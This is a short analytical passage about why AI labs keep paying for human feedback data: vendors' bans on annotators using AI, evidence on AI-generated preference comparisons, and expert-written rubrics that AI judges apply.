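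Vendors forbid workers to use AI because they sell verified human expertise, and because training on AI-written data can make models worse. Olmo's results show that AI-made comparisons don't always harm the model. A better reason for the labs to insist on people is that a model can't reliably supply professional knowledge it doesn't yet have.

The share of this spending that goes to comparisons is unknown because neither the vendors nor the labs publish a breakdown. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is also unknown. Dzieza's interviews suggest that criteria and expert tasks now make up much of the work, but he spoke to many people from Mercor, which specializes in professionals. Interviews at a vendor of more general work might have found many more people rating chats.

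The continued spending is therefore good evidence that labs still need human judgement, but weaker evidence that they need people to choose the better of two answers. An AI judge can apply a rubric written by an expert, so human and AI feedback are often parts of the same system.
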